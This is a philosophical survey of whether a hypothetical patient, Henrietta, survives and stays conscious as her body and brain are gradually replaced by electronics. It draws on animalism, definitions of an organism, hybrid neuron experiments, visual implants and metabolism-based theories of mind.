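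Hershenov raises a practical difficulty for views like Baker's, which separate the person from the animal. If Henrietta and her animal are two beings who share a brain, then when she signs the consent form for her surgery, both think the words "I agree" and both move the pen. The person may be agreeing to her own survival while the animal is helping to authorise its own death. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* treats this as a reason to think there is only one thinker, the animal.

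None of this supports the life-is-necessary thesis. Animalism, the view that each of us is identical to a human animal, does not entail that everything with a mind is alive. Olson says that he does not know whether there could be inorganic people, and that merely thinking about what a person is does not seem to rule them out. He can therefore say that Henrietta no longer exists at stage 5 and that someone else now sits in her chair, thinking and feeling, whereas Long doubts that anyone there feels anything.

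In *Will I ever be a Cyborg?*, which appeared in Russian translation in 2023, Cunha uses a thought experiment about inorganic replacement to argue that Olson's animalism cannot accommodate our very strong intuitions about such cases. If Cunha is right, either animalism fails on its own grounds, or animalists need to revise their account of what an organism is and what it can survive. Cunha also examines Matthew Liao's attempt to reconcile these intuitions with animalism.

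The intuition is strongest for those who assume, as Baker does, that the machine has a mental life like the patient's. Olson has no principled objection to that assumption, so the intuition is a real difficulty for him, though he says he worries less about robotic replacement than about how he can know that he is not, for example, his own thinking head. Long would reject the assumption.

Francescotti (2021), in *Animalism with Psychology*, tries to keep both intuitions by rejecting Olson's second claim. He thinks we are animals but could stop being animals and still exist, much as a student can stop being a student. He wants an account on which we were once foetuses, could survive in a vegetative state, would go with our brains in a transplant, and could survive the gradual replacement of our organic parts.

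His account applies to any person made entirely of physical parts. Call such a person *x* at one time and something at another time *y*. Then *x* is *y* if and only if:

1. *y* is suitably physically continuous with *x*;
2. nothing else at that time that is suitably physically continuous with *x* has more of *x*'s person-making psychology than *y* has;
3. *y* has significantly more of the suitable physical continuity with *x* than anything else that meets the second condition.

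The person-making psychology is whatever capacities make someone a person, perhaps self-awareness and rationality, and what counts is how far they continue from *x* to *y*. Physical continuity does not have to be biological, so Henrietta can meet the first condition at every stage. No other candidate has more of her psychology or is physically closer to her. On Francescotti's account, she survives to stage 5 but is no longer an animal.

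She would survive even if the electronics produced no mind. Francescotti words the second condition so that a person can survive in a vegetative state, where she has no person-making psychology but nothing else has more of it than she does. A mindless android would meet the condition in the same way. Henrietta could therefore still exist at stage 5 without thinking or feeling anything, which would fit Long's view of minds but not his view of who is there. Olson leaves open the reverse case, in which the machine thinks but is not Henrietta.

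The account also has a drawback. If surgeons move someone's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, to another body and leave her old body alive, Francescotti says that she goes with the cerebrum. The body left behind must then be a different animal, even though its heart has never stopped. Olson asks how anyone could create an animal merely by cutting out an organ. Francescotti replies that two animals can share one continuous life. He can say this, but only by giving up the simple idea that one life belongs to one organism, which made Olson's theory attractive.

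### Stages 3, 4 and 5

None of these philosophers discusses Henrietta's five stages, so the table applies their views to her. It covers only whether there is a living organism, not whether she survives or has a mind.

| What an organism needs | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brainstem (Olson in 1997) | No organism | No organism | Not a human organism |
| A living part in control (Pruss) | Probably no organism | Probably no organism | No organism |
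| Organs that work together, with or without a brain (Shewmon) | An organism | Only if the remaining organs still support each other | No organism |
| Regulation from any source (Belshaw) | An organism | Unclear | No organism, unless the android maintains itself |
| Mostly organic parts (Francescotti) | Probably an organism | Probably no organism | No organism |

The case for calling Henrietta an organism at stage 3 is better than the case against. Anyone who holds the brainstem view has to explain why a body whose organs feed, clean and defend each other stops being alive because a perfect substitute for one organ is inorganic. Belshaw shows that Olson's reasons do not establish that it does. The evidence from brain death also supports calling her an organism. It remains doubtful whether her control centre is part of the organism, and the answer may depend on whether her body feeds and repairs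 it.

At stage 4, whether she is still an organism depends on which organs are left. If her gut, liver and blood still nourish the rest of her, there may be a small and badly damaged organism among the machinery. If only some skin and a little muscle remain, and pumps keep them supplied, they are more like donated tissue in a hospital. Belshaw thinks there doesn't have to be an exact point at which a living animal becomes a set of living parts, so some patients at stage 4 may be borderline cases.

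At stage 5 no human animal is left. An android that depends on technicians for power and spare parts is not an organism on any of these views. But Olson's remark about metal parts allows for an artificial organism, and Belshaw suggests that even cars might count as organisms if they could repair and reproduce themselves. If Henrietta's final body could take in its own fuel and rebuild itself, it might be alive, though on Olson's view it would not be Henrietta.

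## Real hybrids and what a patient's reports can show, 1999 to 2026

The nearest experiment to stage 1 of Henrietta's surgery used a circuit board and a piece of a lobster's nervous system.

### The lobster's electronic neuron

In the California spiny lobster, a group of 14 neurons drives the muscles that move shredded food out of the stomach. The group is a central pattern generator, meaning its cells produce a regular rhythm by acting on one another. In the spring of 1999, physicists and biologists at the University of California, San Diego, used an electronic neuron to replace one they had deliberately damaged. According to Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, the remaining living cells had been firing too irregularly to work the muscles, and the natural rhythm returned once the electronic neuron interacted with them. In the university's press release, UCSD (1999),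 Abarbanel said the team had created lobster "epilepsy" and then cured it.

The device was an analog circuit on a printed circuit board, so it was vastly larger than the cell it replaced. The parts cost $7.50. The circuit solved three equations, which Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give along with an optional fourth:

- dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I
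- dy/dt = e − fx² − y
- dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the voltage across the cell's membrane, y is a fast current and z is a slow one. I is a steady input current, and the other letters are constants. The voltage and the fast current together produce a burst of spikes. The slow current builds up during the burst until it stops the firing, then drains away, and the next burst begins. The equations leave out metabolism and repair. According to UCSD, the team found that it needed to control only three variables and could ignore the hundreds involved in each cell's detailed biology.

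This seems to support functionalism. Godfrey-Smith had objected that small differences between a neuron and its replacement would add up, but the rhythm returned even though the constants in these circuits were accurate only to about 5 per cent.

But a stomach rhythm does not require much precision. In a later experiment, Pinto and colleagues connected a four-variable version of the device to a living neuron. When they set the connection to synchronize the two, the bursts coincided but the individual spikes did not. That may be close enough for moving food, but Chalmers's argument requires a copy detailed enough to preserve everything the brain is disposed to do. A copy that matches only the bursts might not qualify.

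The replacement was also more modest than the press release suggests. Pinto and colleagues say the electronic neuron replaced one cell, AB, in its interaction with an isolated pair of others. They had removed the whole cluster of neurons from the lobster and pinned it in a dish, so the rhythm was no longer helping an animal feed.

Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992), in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, had already connected computer-model neurons to a living network in real time, so the San Diego experiment was not quite the first of its kind, although the university claimed it was. Pinto and colleagues credit Le Masson's group with replacing three other types of cell in the same lobster circuit and reproducing many aspects of its rhythm. Those models were much more detailed than San Diego's, with eight kinds of ion channel each. The San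 Diego experiment added evidence that so much detail was unnecessary for this job.

Other neurons may need far more. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to model how a single human pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, turns inputs into outputs. The modellers needed an artificial neural network with five to eight hidden layers, but a single layer was enough when they removed the effect of one kind of receptor. So there is no general answer to how much of a neuron a replacement must copy.

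Living cells also adjust to the device. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added a model neuron to the lobster's circuit and slowed its rhythm. Over the following hours, the living part of the circuit sped up in response. This adds to Godfrey-Smith's worry about parts drifting out of step with neurons, but it also means that neighbouring cells might partly compensate for a slightly mismatched part.

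The San Diego team planned to keep replacing neurons until all 14 were electronic. In a living lobster, this would have been a tiny version of stage 3, confined to one part of the stomach. Later hybrid circuits have mostly joined electronics to living tissue without replacing all of it. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a chip to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, and the two kept up a stable rhythm together. In *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023) did something similar with slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. None of these preparations could report what it was like to be connected to a circuit.

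### Implants in people who can describe what they see

Blind volunteers with electrodes in the visual cortex can say what they experience. Current through an electrode makes the person see a point of light, called a phosphene, and researchers hope to build useful images from many of these points. The *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years when surgeons implanted 96 electrodes. Eighty-eight of them produced phosphenes, and electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate ones. After training, she recognised letters such as L and O. The surgeons took the implant out after six months, as planned.

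Other teams have used more electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes two people with 400 and 512 electrodes, and two occasions when a seizure accompanied stimulation of the cortex. A third recipient of a wireless implant has 544, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Intracortical visual prosthesis* (2026). The Orion device uses only 60, laid on the surface of the brain, and Neurotech Reports says that six blind people received it in 2018 and 2019. Users could find targets the size of a fist with it, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, which adds that producing phosphenes is still far from restoring natural vision.

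UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* explains that electrodes interact and that the same stimulation can have different effects at different times. Adding electrodes therefore does not simply add pixels. In the study it describes, researchers tried to deal with this by modelling how one participant's brain responded. Eyesmart's *AI Helps 'Bionic Eye' Better Talk to the Brain, Study Finds* (2026) reports that they used a deep-learning model to design the stimulation patterns. At the start of 2026, no cortical implant for blindness was yet in ordinary clinical use.

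The implant does some of the work of the eye and the optic nerve, and the patient's living cortex does the rest, so these patients are not at stage 2, or even clearly at stage 1. *Advances in neuroprostheses* notes that such devices may suit most people who have lost their sight, except those whose blindness comes from damage to the cortex. Those patients would need a replacement like Henrietta's.

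Memory prostheses are similarly limited, because they help a living hippocampus store memories but do not store memories themselves. In trials with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, researchers stimulated it with patterns based on its own earlier activity, and some patients then did better on memory tests.

In one recent case, researchers tested a report that they did not at first believe. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 65 who had been completely blind for more than three years after damage to both optic nerves. Two days after surgeons implanted 100 electrodes in his visual cortex, while the team was testing some of them, he said that he could see lights and movement in front of him. The researchers explained that implants can cause spontaneous visual effects, but he insisted that he could see people moving. One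 of the researchers then held their arms in different positions, and he described the position correctly every time.

Later tests supported his reports. Within a month, with the implant switched off, he had top scores for detecting light and judging the direction of movement. Scalp recordings began to show clear electrical responses to visual patterns, which had been almost undetectable before the operation. He could eventually read large letters, and 18 months after surgeons removed the electrodes he still saw better than before the implant. Alfaro and colleagues stress that this is a single case. The improvement was also in his own eyesight rather than artificial vision.

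The researchers believed him because he could do things that a blind man could not do, and because his brain responded to light. More tests of either kind would not settle a doubt about whether Henrietta sees anything at stage 3, because she already passes every eye test and, by stipulation, the signals in her nervous system are the ones that used to accompany sight.

### Muscle robots, steered insects and hybrots

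Other researchers have put living tissue under artificial control. Some have built small robots from cultured muscle on a flexible frame. In 2019 a group tested a swimmer powered by skeletal muscle connected to living nerves. The muscle contracted in response to light, and the swimmer moved at less than a micrometre per second.

Like Henrietta, the swimming robot has living muscle that moves when something outside the muscle triggers it. But somebody else keeps the robot's muscle alive. The robot has no gut or heart, and it doesn't swim to find food. It is not an organism by the definition used for Henrietta, so Long would have no reason to say that it wants to get anywhere.

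Living insects fitted with electrodes are physically more like Henrietta. Researchers have used the electrodes to make beetles and cockroaches turn, or start and stop moving, on command. A steered beetle is an organism, and electronics control some of what its legs or wings do. Its own brain and nerve cords still keep it upright and regulate its breathing, and they keep working when the signals stop. The electronics serve the operator's purposes, as in Ziff's robots, whereas Henrietta's electronics serve her own body.

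A brain-dead patient in intensive care is in some ways closer to stage 3 than the muscle robot or the insect is, because her organs work together without her brain. However, no device makes her walk or talk.

Robots run by cultured neurons, known as hybrots (short for "hybrid robots"), reverse the arrangement. In an early version from 2003, Steve Potter's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology placed thousands of rat neurons on a chip with 60 electrodes. The neurons' activity drove a small robot, and signals from its light sensors went back to the cells. Kevin Warwick's robot Gordon used about 300,000 rat neurons, and Discover's *Rat Neurons Build a "Biological Brain" for a Robot* reported that it swerved away from a wall eight times out of ten. In 2020, Amaducci, Elices and colleagues connected a robot to a living central pattern generator, the same general kind of circuit as the one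 in the lobster (*Hybrid robot driven by a closed-loop interaction*). Pablo Varona worked on this experiment in Madrid and on the lobster experiment in San Diego, which placed an electronic cell among living ones.

Hybrots resemble C. L. Moore's dancer, though they have far less brain. If a mind needed only living neurons that control a body, Gordon would have a better claim to one than Henrietta at stage 3, which is hard to believe given what each can do. Someone who thinks minds require living neurons can reply that such neurons are necessary but not sufficient, and that 300,000 cells in a dish lack the structure of a brain.

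Long's idea of animate behaviour gives a different reason to doubt that Gordon wants to avoid the wall. Gordon's living neurons need nutrients and a suitable temperature to survive. But the incubator meets those needs, and hitting a wall does the cells no harm, so swerving does nothing for the only living part of Gordon. When Henrietta reaches for a glass of water, a non-living controller moves her hand, but the movement gets her cells the water they need. If the link between needs and behaviour matters, as Long thinks, someone could improve a hybrot by letting its cells take in nutrients only when it reached one corner of its pen. This would remove one of Long's objections, though it is not obvious that the cells would feel hungry.

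### Susan Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed testing whether chips can support consciousness by using them to replace parts of the human cortex, if engineers learn how. She described the idea in a TEDx talk and defended it in a letter that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel published on his blog.

In Schneider's example, set in 2045, surgeons keep a patient awake while they use a chip to replace a part of her brain that is responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If part of her visual field disappears, she will probably notice, which would suggest that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers tried for years to make a better one and still failed, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that the material cannot give rise to consciousness. If the patient notices no loss, the material is suitable in principle. A machine built from the same chips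 might still not be conscious, because its parts might not have the right organisation.

A reader of the blog pointed out that failure would prove less than this. If surgeons had used a piece of a friend's brain instead of a chip, and it had not restored the patient's sight, we would not conclude that the friend's tissue was incapable of consciousness, because it might only be incapable of contributing to the patient's. Schwitzgebel agreed, but did not think this ruined the test.

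Success is harder to interpret, because the patient may sincerely say that everything looks normal and be wrong. Schneider calls a device that does this a "sham qualia chip". She accepts that someone could make one, but she thinks that fooling a patient about her whole visual experience would take deliberate, expensive effort. She concludes that we would know the chip was a fake, unless we lived in what she calls a "zombie dictatorship". Schwitzgebel was not sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one.

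His doubt seems justified, because nobody would have to intend the deception. In one study summarised in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, researchers adjusted the stimulation for three blind volunteers according to what the volunteers said they saw, and there is hardly any other way to do it. Engineers developing a replacement for visual cortex would presumably work in the same way, keeping the designs whose users reported normal sight and discarding the others. If a design produced the reports without the sight, the engineers would keep it too.

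Chalmers's fading qualia argument is meant to show that an attentive, rational patient could not be so badly wrong about her own experience. If it succeeds, her reports are good evidence, but the surgery adds little to what the argument has already shown, which is that a chip with the right organisation preserves experience. If it fails, her reports are not enough. The chip test therefore does less to settle the dispute than it first appears to.

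The test also depends on how closely the chip matches the tissue it replaces. If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the old tissue would have sent, the patient will report no change, whatever has happened to her experience. If it sends different signals, she may well report a loss, but the difference in signals could explain that loss whatever the chip is made of. Schneider wanted a test for technology that people might actually build, and she expects that real chips may work faster than the tissue or copy it poorly. This makes her test more realistic, but a bad result could then be due to the chip's design rather than to silicon. Years of failed designs would make that explanation less likely without ruling it out.

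At stage 1, the patient still has living brain tissue, but her reports can't show whether a perfect chip has changed her experience. Suppose surgeons replaced only the tissue that handles the left half of her visual field and asked her to compare the two sides, expecting her to notice if the left looked dimmer. She would need signals from both sides to compare them, and a perfect chip supplies the same signals as the tissue it replaced, so she would say that they look the same. By stage 3, she has no living brain tissue left to make the comparison.

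### Two kinds of biological naturalism

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) turn this difficulty into a general argument about biological naturalism, the family of views on which consciousness depends on biological processes and not on computation alone. They divide these views into two types by whether they hold that living brains can process information in ways that nothing else can.

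According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. One version attributes the brain's consciousness to a physical difference that doesn't change the computation. For example, an AND gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, can be made from electrical circuits or water pipes, and it does the same computation either way.

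Klatzmann and Doerig argue against Type A by imagining a patient who has a chip in place of a part of the brain that is crucial for consciousness. Type A allows that the chip could process information as the tissue did. If it did, the rest of her brain would work as usual, and she would behave the same way in every experiment and still insist that she is conscious. But every test of consciousness relies on what people report or do. Even a brain measurement must first be checked against reports. Klatzmann and Doerig therefore call the claim that she has lost any consciousness "scientifically inert", because no experiment could support it.

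They think blind patients with implants already bring us closer to such a case. They argue that a Type A theorist must always doubt these patients' reports because the implant is not biological, although researchers know only from those reports that the electrodes produce conscious sight. This objection seems unfair. The electrodes stimulate living cortex, and Type A allows living cortex to produce experience when the stimulus is artificial. People also see flashes when something presses on their eyes, and nobody doubts their reports just because pressure caused the flashes. The problem would arise only if the device replaced the cortex.

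According to Type B, only living things are conscious because living brains process information in special ways. Experiments can test this claim, but Klatzmann and Doerig require its supporters to show both that some way of processing information is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Supporters should be able to predict that a person will be conscious when that kind of processing is present and unconscious when it is absent.

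So far, evidence that a process matters for consciousness has tended to come without evidence that only living cells can carry it out, and vice versa. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive most of their inputs, but nobody has shown that electronics could not combine signals in the same way. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, lists many other features of brain cells that simple artificial neurons leave out. For example, dendrites release neurotransmitters as well as receiving them, and cells called glia, which are not neurons, affect learning. A replacement for brain cells would therefore be complicated. But the many-layered network described by Patel and colleagues reproduced the inputs and outputs of a human neuron, so a process can be very complicated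 without being unique to living cells.

Klatzmann and Doerig discuss a more fundamental difference, which is that the brain's voltages and chemical gradients vary continuously, while a digital computer stores every quantity with limited precision. A computer therefore cannot follow the exact course of a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow quickly. The weather is also chaotic, yet a computer model can capture how hurricanes form, how big they are and how fast they move. A supporter of Type B would have to explain why consciousness depends on the exact course of events in the brain rather than on the general pattern. The lobster's neurons were also chaotic when isolated, yet an electronic neuron restored the rhythm even though it could not have followed the lost cell's exact course.

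If Type B is true, no electronics could do everything that Henrietta's brain did, so the woman at stage 3, whose signals and behaviour stay the same, could not exist. Real surgeons would encounter problems before they finished the replacement. Perhaps the patient would become confused, or stop recognising faces, when they had replaced a tenth of her cortex. That would be evidence that the chips had failed to do something her neurons did, but it would take further work to show that this function was essential to consciousness. Functionalists could accept this result, just as Chalmers could accept that silicon cannot duplicate a neuron.

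Searle imagines a patient whose experience shrinks while her behaviour stays the same. This case belongs with Type A, because her doctors could never find out what had happened to her.

### Untestable and possibly true

A biological naturalist can reply that a claim may be true even if nobody can test it. Klatzmann and Doerig concede this about Type A, writing that "in principle, this could be true". Presumably Henrietta either feels her headache or doesn't, and it would be surprising if that depended on which experiments people could do. If she feels nothing, the chauvinist who called her cold and dead inside is right, even if he can't prove it.

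The reply is stronger than it may seem, because functionalism faces the same problem. Suppose a functionalist cites Henrietta's reports as evidence that her experience has survived. Type A predicts the same reports. If the reports cannot show that her experience has gone, it is hard to see how they could show that it is still there. The experiments therefore favour neither view, and each side can call the other's view untestable.

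A functionalist may answer, as Lycan did, that we should believe people who say they are in pain unless we have a reason not to. The naturalist will say that we learned to trust such reports from people with living brains, and that a patient with no living neurons is too different for us to extend that trust to her. Neither can settle this by examining her, so both have to rely on more general arguments, such as those about whether it is simpler to suppose that experience accompanies organisation wherever it occurs or only in living tissue.

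The complaint has less force against Long and Ziff, because their arguments don't depend on an experimental test. Ziff's claim is about language, and nobody expects an experiment to confirm what a word means. Long would not expect a brain scan to distinguish the woman at stage 3 from the android at stage 5. Both arguments still have to hold up as philosophy, and they may not.

The problem is more serious for someone who presents biological naturalism as a scientific theory. Klatzmann and Doerig apply their argument to the suggestion that consciousness depends on a living system continually producing itself. If self-production lets a brain process information in some special way, supporters of this view can describe that processing and look for its effects. If self-production is supposed to matter even without observable effects, the view becomes a form of Type A. A testable answer to Lycan's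 question about metabolism would likewise have to specify what a metabolising brain can do that Henrietta's electronics cannot.

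## Accounts that tie mind to metabolism, 2007 to 2026

Several philosophers and scientists have since proposed answers to Lycan's question of what metabolism has to do with experience. Each answer can be tested at stage 3 by asking whether Henrietta's living body is enough for experience or whether her control centre would have to metabolise too. Peter Godfrey-Smith comes closest to judging a case like hers, while the others' views on it must be inferred.

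### Self-production and a point of view

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system continually makes the parts that carry out its own processes, and those processes maintain a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting apart. Seth notes that a car factory produces cars, not itself. A computer doesn't produce itself either.

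The philosopher Evan Thompson, who had worked with Varela, argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that an organism has a point of view because it produces itself. One of his examples is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. Since the bacterium has to keep making itself, some things in the water are good for it and others are bad, and it behaves accordingly. Thompson saw this as a very simple form of what minds do. He did not conclude that bacteria feel anything, because he thought felt experience probably depends on a nervous system.

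Long needed a reason why things matter to a living body and not to the android. Thompson can supply one, because the two stay in existence in different ways. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Seth quotes: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Someone can switch the android off, leave it in a cupboard for a year and switch it on again, whereas a woman whose metabolism stops for an hour is normally dead. The contrast is not absolute, since clinics store frozen embryos for years and some tiny animals survive being dried out. It still holds between most organisms and most machines, and it does not depend on who built them or why.

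Henrietta does well on this test at stage 3. If her control centre stopped, she would stop breathing, and her body would soon be beyond repair. The control centre on its own is more like the android, because her body did not produce it and it would sit in her skull undamaged until someone restored the power. But Thompson attributes the point of view to the organism, and most of Henrietta's body still produces itself. It seems to follow that she has a point of view in his minimal sense, regardless of what is in her skull.

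Whether Henrietta also has experiences depends on what Thompson would require of a nervous system. He considers the nervous system autonomous, a broader notion than autopoiesis that covers networks whose processes depend on one another and together make up a single system. Electronic circuits could presumably form such a network without manufacturing their own parts, so his view does not rule out that she has experiences, though he does not say that electronics could do the work of neurons.

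### Godfrey-Smith's steps from metabolism to experience

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, credits Thompson's book as an influence but pays more attention to the physics of cells. Metabolism happens at the nanometre scale in water, whose molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. These collisions make motion at that scale random, so nothing there moves with the regularity of a machine. A cell functions by nudging this random motion in useful directions.

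Godfrey-Smith responds to an old argument by Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith argues that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill, so our sense that mere mechanism could never feel anything is a poor guide to what living matter can do. This weakens Leibniz's argument but doesn't show that a mill could not perceive.

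Godfrey-Smith next connects metabolism to what he calls proto-cognition, which includes sensing events and responding in ways that keep the system alive. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago. If conditions are improving, it keeps swimming straight, and if they are getting worse, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it maintains no metabolism and does not control its own boundaries, so he thinks the bacterium has a point of view in a richer sense than the camera does. He is unsure how closely metabolism and proto-cognition are connected. All the bacterial genomes he knew of included at least some genes for responding to outside conditions, but a metabolism in an easy enough environment might continue without such responses.

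He prefers to say that experience requires a richer kind of sensing and action, though he doesn't dismiss biopsychism, the view that every living thing has some experience. Nervous systems probably appeared around 700 million years ago, and from about 540 million years ago animals had legs, claws and sophisticated eyes. He thinks experience came in degrees from then on. Its oldest forms may have been feelings like thirst or shortness of breath, which register the state of the body.

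This last step is the hardest to defend, because people do a lot of sensing and acting without any experience. Some patients deny that they can see an object but reach for it accurately. A critic could conclude that experience evolved late, with whatever extra processing those patients lack. Godfrey-Smith answers that the later processing may have transformed an older kind of experience, leaving some of it so far in the background that people can hardly report it. This is possible, but the older experience would then be difficult to look for.

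He comments on the cyborg when discussing Chalmers's thought experiments, one of which he describes as "human body plus silicon-based controller". He writes that such an agent would be "a quite different system" and that nothing compels us to believe it has "the kind of experience characteristic of human life". His claim is that we would have no reason to think Henrietta's experience at stage 3 was like ours, not that she would feel nothing.

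Godfrey-Smith also does not count her living body in her favor. In an ordinary brain, the same cells process information and keep themselves alive, and each activity affects the other. At stage 3, electronics have taken over the information processing, while metabolism continues elsewhere. Unlike Searle, Godfrey-Smith thinks electronic processing is real and that an electronic system can learn and remember. But he also thinks the detailed activity of living cells is part of what a human mind does. So a living body around the controller is apparently not enough. The controller, or something very closely tied to it, would have to reproduce what he calls "living activity".

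By 2023 Godfrey-Smith had put more weight on nervous systems and less on metabolism. He stressed that brains combine specific connections, through which each neuron affects particular other neurons, with slow, diffuse electrical rhythms across large numbers of cells, the kind that electrodes on the scalp record as brain waves.

Some of his evidence comes from flies. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so that brain recordings would show which flicker the fly's brain was following. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with its flicker. An earlier study had found that activity in the same range dropped during a sleep-like state. Because attention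 and sleep are closely related to experience in humans, he suspects that these rhythms are too.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks these rhythms suit what experience is like. At any moment a person is attending to something, with other things in the background, and her mood and tiredness affect the whole experience. A diffuse rhythm that many influences can disturb at once seems a natural basis for this. Ned Block raised the good objection that flickering electric lights might be expected to disturb these rhythms all day without any obvious effect on experience, and Godfrey-Smith had no reply ready.

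This is why he could say that a conscious artefact might not have to be alive. It would need activity of this kind in its control system, which Henrietta's living body does not supply. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a robot with good senses already comes closer to having a perspective, and that the remaining issue is the physical nature of its control system. The same should hold for Henrietta and for the android she becomes. Whether either is a candidate for experience depends on whether her electronics have real brain-like rhythms.

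He adds that hybrids of neurons and electronics may soon raise practical problems "when they have enough on the neural side". By "enough" he probably does not mean a large number of neurons. At stage 3, Henrietta still has the nerve cells in her gut, which far outnumber those in a fly's brain, but nobody thinks that the gut has experiences of its own.

### Regulating the body, down to the cell

Seth's argument begins with the theory of perception he favours, on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, compares them with those that arrive, and adjusts its guess about what caused them. What a person consciously sees is the brain's best guess. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but these predictions serve less to find out what is there than to keep bodily conditions within limits. When a person stands up, for example, their blood pressure has to rise briefly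 or they will faint. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this kind of control.

So far an electronic control centre could do everything the argument requires. Seth goes further by noticing that regulation does not stop at the brain. Each neuron is also busy keeping itself intact, and this affects when it fires. He finds no level at which the business of staying alive ends and mere hardware begins. A further idea, the free energy principle, is supposed to tie the levels together. In its simplest form it uses a quantity

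F = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability that the system's model assigns to its sensory signals s. D is never negative and measures how far the system's current guess about the causes of those signals falls short of the best possible guess. The first term is large when the signals are surprising. A system can lower F by improving its guess or by acting so that it receives the signals it expects. An organism that keeps F low tends to stay in the states it needs, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. Seth suggests that the free energy involved in perception and the free energy that drives metabolism may in some physical sense be the same, though he acknowledges that scientists dispute this.

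The formula has no term for living cells. An electronic controller that kept Henrietta's blood pressure where she needed it could lower F as well as a brain can. Seth says that in brains the process is continuous and probably depends on the material, and that a computer program is only a poor copy of it. That may be true, but it is a claim about brains that the formula doesn't contain. He also cites a principle of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The principle helps connect thinking with energy use, but it also applies to electronics.

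Seth says that if he is right, a conscious artefact would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds. He allows that robots might regulate themselves to preserve their energy and structure, but without self-production. He does not say what he thinks of a living body with an electronic controller. Henrietta seems to meet his condition as far as regulation goes but to fail it inside the skull, where the circuits that make the predictions do not maintain themselves. Seth writes that "the change of experience does not always entail the experience of change", so if her experience changed during the surgery, he would not necessarily expect her to report it.

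Neurons keep themselves alive while they regulate the body, but this does not show that their regulation counts as feeling only because they keep themselves alive. A proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane would help to fill this gap. As Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, cells keep themselves going by maintaining a voltage across their membranes, about 150 millivolts across 5 nanometres. When food or oxygen runs low, the electric field changes, and this alters the shape of thousands of proteins at once. Lane thinks this is the root of feeling, because a single physical change reflects the cell's whole condition.

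In complex animals, Lane gives the main role to mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with most of their energy, and proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting them. Researchers can test that proposal, which makes his answer to Lycan more useful than a general remark about the importance of life. If he is right, Henrietta's electronics at stage 3 would presumably lack the fields that mitochondria generate. Her liver would still be full of mitochondria, but nobody supposes that they make the liver conscious, so the ones that matter would have to be in the cells that do the thinking.

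Other writers give the whole body a larger role. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Thomas Fuchs argues that the background feeling of being alive comes from the self-regulation of the whole organism, not from the brain's computations about the body. Michael Timothy Bennett and co-authors hold that experience arose because natural selection favoured organisms that act to stay alive, and that information has no felt quality for a system that could not cease to exist. Henrietta's body regulates itself, she descends from organisms that natural selection shaped, and she can die, so both accounts seem to support her having experience at stage 3. They are less definite about what her body contributes to a particular experience, such as the look of a red jersey, once electronics do all the processing that used to go with it.

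### Electrochemical signals and inseparable computation

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Ned Block starts from the question of whether it matters how a brain carries out its computations, not from self-maintenance. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises his distinction between the causal role a process fills and the "subcomputational" mechanism that fills it. Two devices may do the same computation using different mechanisms, and Block thinks many theories of consciousness overlook the possibility that the mechanism is what counts.

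Block has a particular mechanism in mind, the conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. In 2022, as Pelczar reports in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure can feel work this way. "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant", he wrote. Block is not demanding metabolism. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him in 2026, understands him to be open to different chemical reactions doing the same sort of physiology.

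If the mechanism is what matters, Henrietta's heart and skin are irrelevant. Her control centre lacks the required mechanism if it is entirely electrical, but might have it if it sent signals across small gaps by releasing chemicals, even though it was not alive. This is an inference, since Block does not discuss stage 3, but it fits his remarks about replacing neurons with chips. He thinks stories about such replacements beg the question if they assume that experience must survive whenever behaviour does.

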